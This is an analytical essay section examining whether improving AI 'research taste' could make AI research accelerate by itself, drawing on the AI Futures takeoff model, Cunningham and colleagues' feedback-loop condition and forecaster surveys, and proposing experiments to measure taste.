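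### Whether taste can feed on itself

Very rapid progress requires more than good taste. Each improvement in AI has to improve taste enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, software efficiency S, which measures how well a laboratory turns computing power into capability, improves at the rate

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × taste × X,

where X is the number of experiments the laboratory can carry out, adjusted for labour and compute, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Suppose that X and the training hardware stay fixed, and that every doubling of S produces m doublings of taste. Taste is then proportional to S^m, and the growth rate of S is proportional to

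S^(m−β).

If m is greater than β, software improves faster and faster, which the group calls a "taste-only singularity". If m is smaller than β, progress slows down.

We can also work out how quickly it speeds up or slows down. For taste to double, S has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/m), which changes the growth rate by a factor of 2^(1−β/m). Each doubling of taste therefore takes

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

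times as long as the one before. The group's median estimates correspond to β = 0.315 and m = 0.248, which gives b ≈ 1.2, so each doubling takes about 20% longer. In AI 2027, b was about 0.7. If the first doubling took a year, ten doublings would take about 3.2 years with b = 0.7 and about 26 years with b = 1.2.

A fairly small error in m could reverse the result, because m would need to be only 27% higher to exceed β. The group based its estimate of how quickly taste improves on how quickly AIs had passed through the human range on other measures. When the simulations use Lifland's estimates of the uncertainty, 38% have a taste-only singularity, and 17% are at least as explosive as AI 2027.

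Progress can continue in the rest, because the full model also includes growing computing power and some benefit from automated coding. In half of the simulations, superintelligence arrives within about five years of the full automation of coding. Lifland and Kokotajlo also considered factors outside the model, and their own medians were shorter, at two years and 1.5 years respectively.

The new model also gives a lower estimate of how much AI was already helping. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says the scenario had AI speeding up software progress by a factor of 1.5 in early 2026. With his median estimates, the December 2025 model gives a factor of 1.1 for the same period.

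*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds a condition about how long each loop takes, from better AI to better research and back to better AI. In theory, growth can reach infinity in finite time only if this time rapidly approaches zero. For example, infinitely many loops would fit into a year if they took 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on. If every loop includes a training run of at least a month, no more than 12 will fit, however much each one improves the AI. Growth could still be faster than exponential if successive loops brought larger and larger improvements. Better prediction would shorten the loop by removing trials, but a laboratory would still have to train the next model.

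### What a fifty-fold advantage requires

The selection formula implies much smaller benefits from better taste. If the average idea makes no difference, the top pick's expected gain is proportional to the correlation r. A perfect predictor has an r of 1, so it could be 3.7 times better than the median researcher only if the researcher's r were 0.27 or less. A 50-fold advantage would require the researcher's r to be 0.02 or less, which is close to choosing ideas at random.

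Part of the difference may come from what people mean by "50 times better". Kokotajlo and Lifland describe tenfold better taste as needing a tenth of the resources for the same progress. In their group's newer model, progress is proportional to taste times the number of experiments, so multiplying either by ten has the same effect. The effects differ in the selection formula, where the best of 1,000 random ideas is on average only 1.7 times as far above the mean as the best of 20, although finding it takes 50 times as many trials. An AI could therefore save a laboratory 98% of its trials without making its best improvement anywhere near 50 times larger.

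Other assumptions allow much larger gains. In the earlier example where the average idea made a model worse by one standard deviation, a perfect predictor's top pick from 100 ideas improved it by 1.51 standard deviations. With r = 0.41, the top pick would improve it by only 0.03 standard deviations. The perfect predictor's improvement is about 50 times as large, mostly because the weaker predictor's is so close to zero.

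The pace of AI progress could also depend on a few exceptionally good ideas, as Gundlach and colleagues' estimates suggest it has so far. If the value of the best idea grows with the square root of the number considered, the best of 2,500 would be about 50 times as valuable as a typical one. Tests of AI predictions have mostly covered ordinary changes, so they don't show whether an AI could recognise the best idea without any trials.

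The AI Futures Project's definition of "taste" includes setting research directions and learning from results, as well as ranking ideas. Suppose an AI were four times better than the median researcher at proposing ideas, four times better at choosing among them and three times better at learning from each result. If these advantages multiplied, it would be 48 times better overall. But the advantages might overlap, because careful ranking helps less when nearly all the proposals are good.

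The benefits measured so far are much smaller than the 50-fold figure. Foster and colleagues' agent reached the same score about 1.6 times as fast when it used a language model's rankings as when it chose at random. A more capable model might do better, but the 50-fold figure is extrapolated from opinions about human researchers to abilities far beyond any human's.

### Estimates of the whole feedback loop

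Taste is one of several ways in which better AI could speed up AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid modelling each one separately. They ask how much more productive research becomes when AI gets more capable, whatever the reason, and derive a condition for progress that keeps accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power:

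(return to research) × (rise in research productivity per point of capability) × (points of capability from better algorithms) > 1.

They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts AI models on a common scale. They set the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research inputs, at 1 because efficiency and inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They put the last term at 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the feedback to sustain an acceleration by itself, research productivity must rise by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, for each point. Their rough estimate for the period since the launch of coding agents is 9%, which makes the product about 0.6. On these figures, the feedback is too weak, though they think it has been getting stronger.

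This conclusion depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency and research inputs are growing. Cunningham and colleagues also mention an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research inputs still triple each year, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below their estimate of 9%. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

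Two researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, co-wrote the paper. In a note about it, they call the calibration "very loose" and say the most uncertain link is the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress (METR, 2026). They discuss several reasons why an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data and of compute for experiments, but find none of the evidence overwhelming. They do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

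An acceleration could fade if AI helps with only some kinds of research. Suppose that a training run has two parts, each of which uses half the computing time, and AIs learn to predict improvements to only one of them. Even if that part eventually takes no time, the run becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures, in which case progress might come in spurts.

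Cunningham and colleagues also draw on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for the research group Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill consider the existing data too weak to show whether software progress could accelerate by itself. Counts of papers are a poor measure of research effort because researchers borrow ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in language models, which owe much to work on computer vision. Figures for a company's own staff and chips leave out the academic research it uses. Estimates of the return to research fall on both sides of 1, the value that separates acceleration from slowdown.

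Even without a hard ceiling, fixed compute could greatly reduce the return. When ρ = 0, economists often estimate each input's weight from its share of total cost. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that staff accounted for about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If compute accounts for the other two thirds, doubling labour multiplies research effort by only 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26. A return of 1 would fall to about a third when only labour grows. Better taste could offset some of this loss by making each experiment more valuable, but these data don't show by how much.

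Forecasters who don't share a model also disagree. In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with excellent records on general forecasting questions. They asked how likely it was that effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms, would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

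When participants supposed that AIs outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5%. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the survey thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained far more sceptical. The survey was small, and some participants seem to have understood the definitions differently. Still, even the experts thought a threefold acceleration by 2029 unlikely, while in AI 2027, AIs that match the best researchers speed up software progress 25-fold.

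### How to measure the value of taste

The most direct way to measure the compute bottleneck would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but note that it would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option would be for laboratories to ask their managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be opinions, like those of Kokotajlo and Lifland's friends, but they would come from the people who decide how to allocate researchers and compute.

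Such experiments would help to estimate ρ, but not the value of taste. The commenter who calculated the 50-fold figure called for experiments on taste itself and was considering running some. Another participant replied that some already existed, including Wen and colleagues' test of choosing between research ideas. This participant thought they showed that AIs were at about the level of a PhD student at a top university. However, these tests don't measure how much faster a laboratory would progress if it picked the better idea more often.

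To find that out, researchers could separate choosing experiments from carrying them out. Median researchers, top researchers and several AI models would each direct the same coding agents with the same compute, starting from the same training recipe. Another group of agents would pick ideas at random from a shared list. After several rounds, the researchers would compare how much each recipe improved and how many trials each group needed to reach a given improvement. They would have to repeat the comparison on larger models, because an AI could learn to find changes that help only small ones.

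This would test two of the AI Futures Project's estimates. If they are right, top researchers should achieve several times as much as median ones with the same experiments, and an AI with ten times the effective compute of another should have 10^0.248 ≈ 1.8 times its taste (m = 0.248). If the improvement between successive AI models were well below 1.8 times, a taste-only singularity would be much less likely than the group's estimate of 38%. If it were above about 2.1 times, which corresponds to m = 0.315, taste would be improving faster than ideas become harder to find, by the group's median estimate.
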